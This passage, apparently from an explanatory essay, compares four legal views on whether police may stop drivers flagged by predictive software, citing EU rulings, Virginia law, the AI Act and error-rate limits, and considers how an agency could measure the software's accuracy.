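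Existing law gives most support to the third view. The EU passenger ruling blocks a match unless a reviewer finds grounds for reasonable suspicion, and in Virginia, an alert alone does not justify a stop. The AI Act goes further and can ban software that relies solely on profiling. A supporter of the third view might find a ban excessive, because the driver would lose little if officers used a flag only as a reason to check public business records and dropped it when they found nothing. But there is reason for caution, since an officer who has already seen the flag may find an ordinary trip suspicious.

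Someone who judges by error rates would be the quickest to reject the flag today and might be the first to accept a more accurate one. The EU court and M-25-21 both called on agencies to look for mistakes, but neither set a limit on how many were acceptable. This view would add a numerical limit, along with a duty to publish results and to stop using a system that exceeded it.

Suppose the developer raised the hit rate from 0.9% to one in three. The first view would still forbid the scan, the second would still require a judge to approve each stage, and the third would still require officers to explain why they suspected this driver. Only the fourth might now let them stop her on the flag alone, if the total number of innocent drivers stopped stayed within the limit.

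An agency that tried to satisfy the last two views together would need to know what flagged drivers were doing to calculate a hit rate, but it would not be allowed to stop them on the flag alone to find out. It could run the software without telling officers whom it had flagged, then compare the flags with later arrests made for other reasons. That would spare innocent drivers from being stopped because of a flag, but it would count any trafficker whom police never caught as a false alarm.
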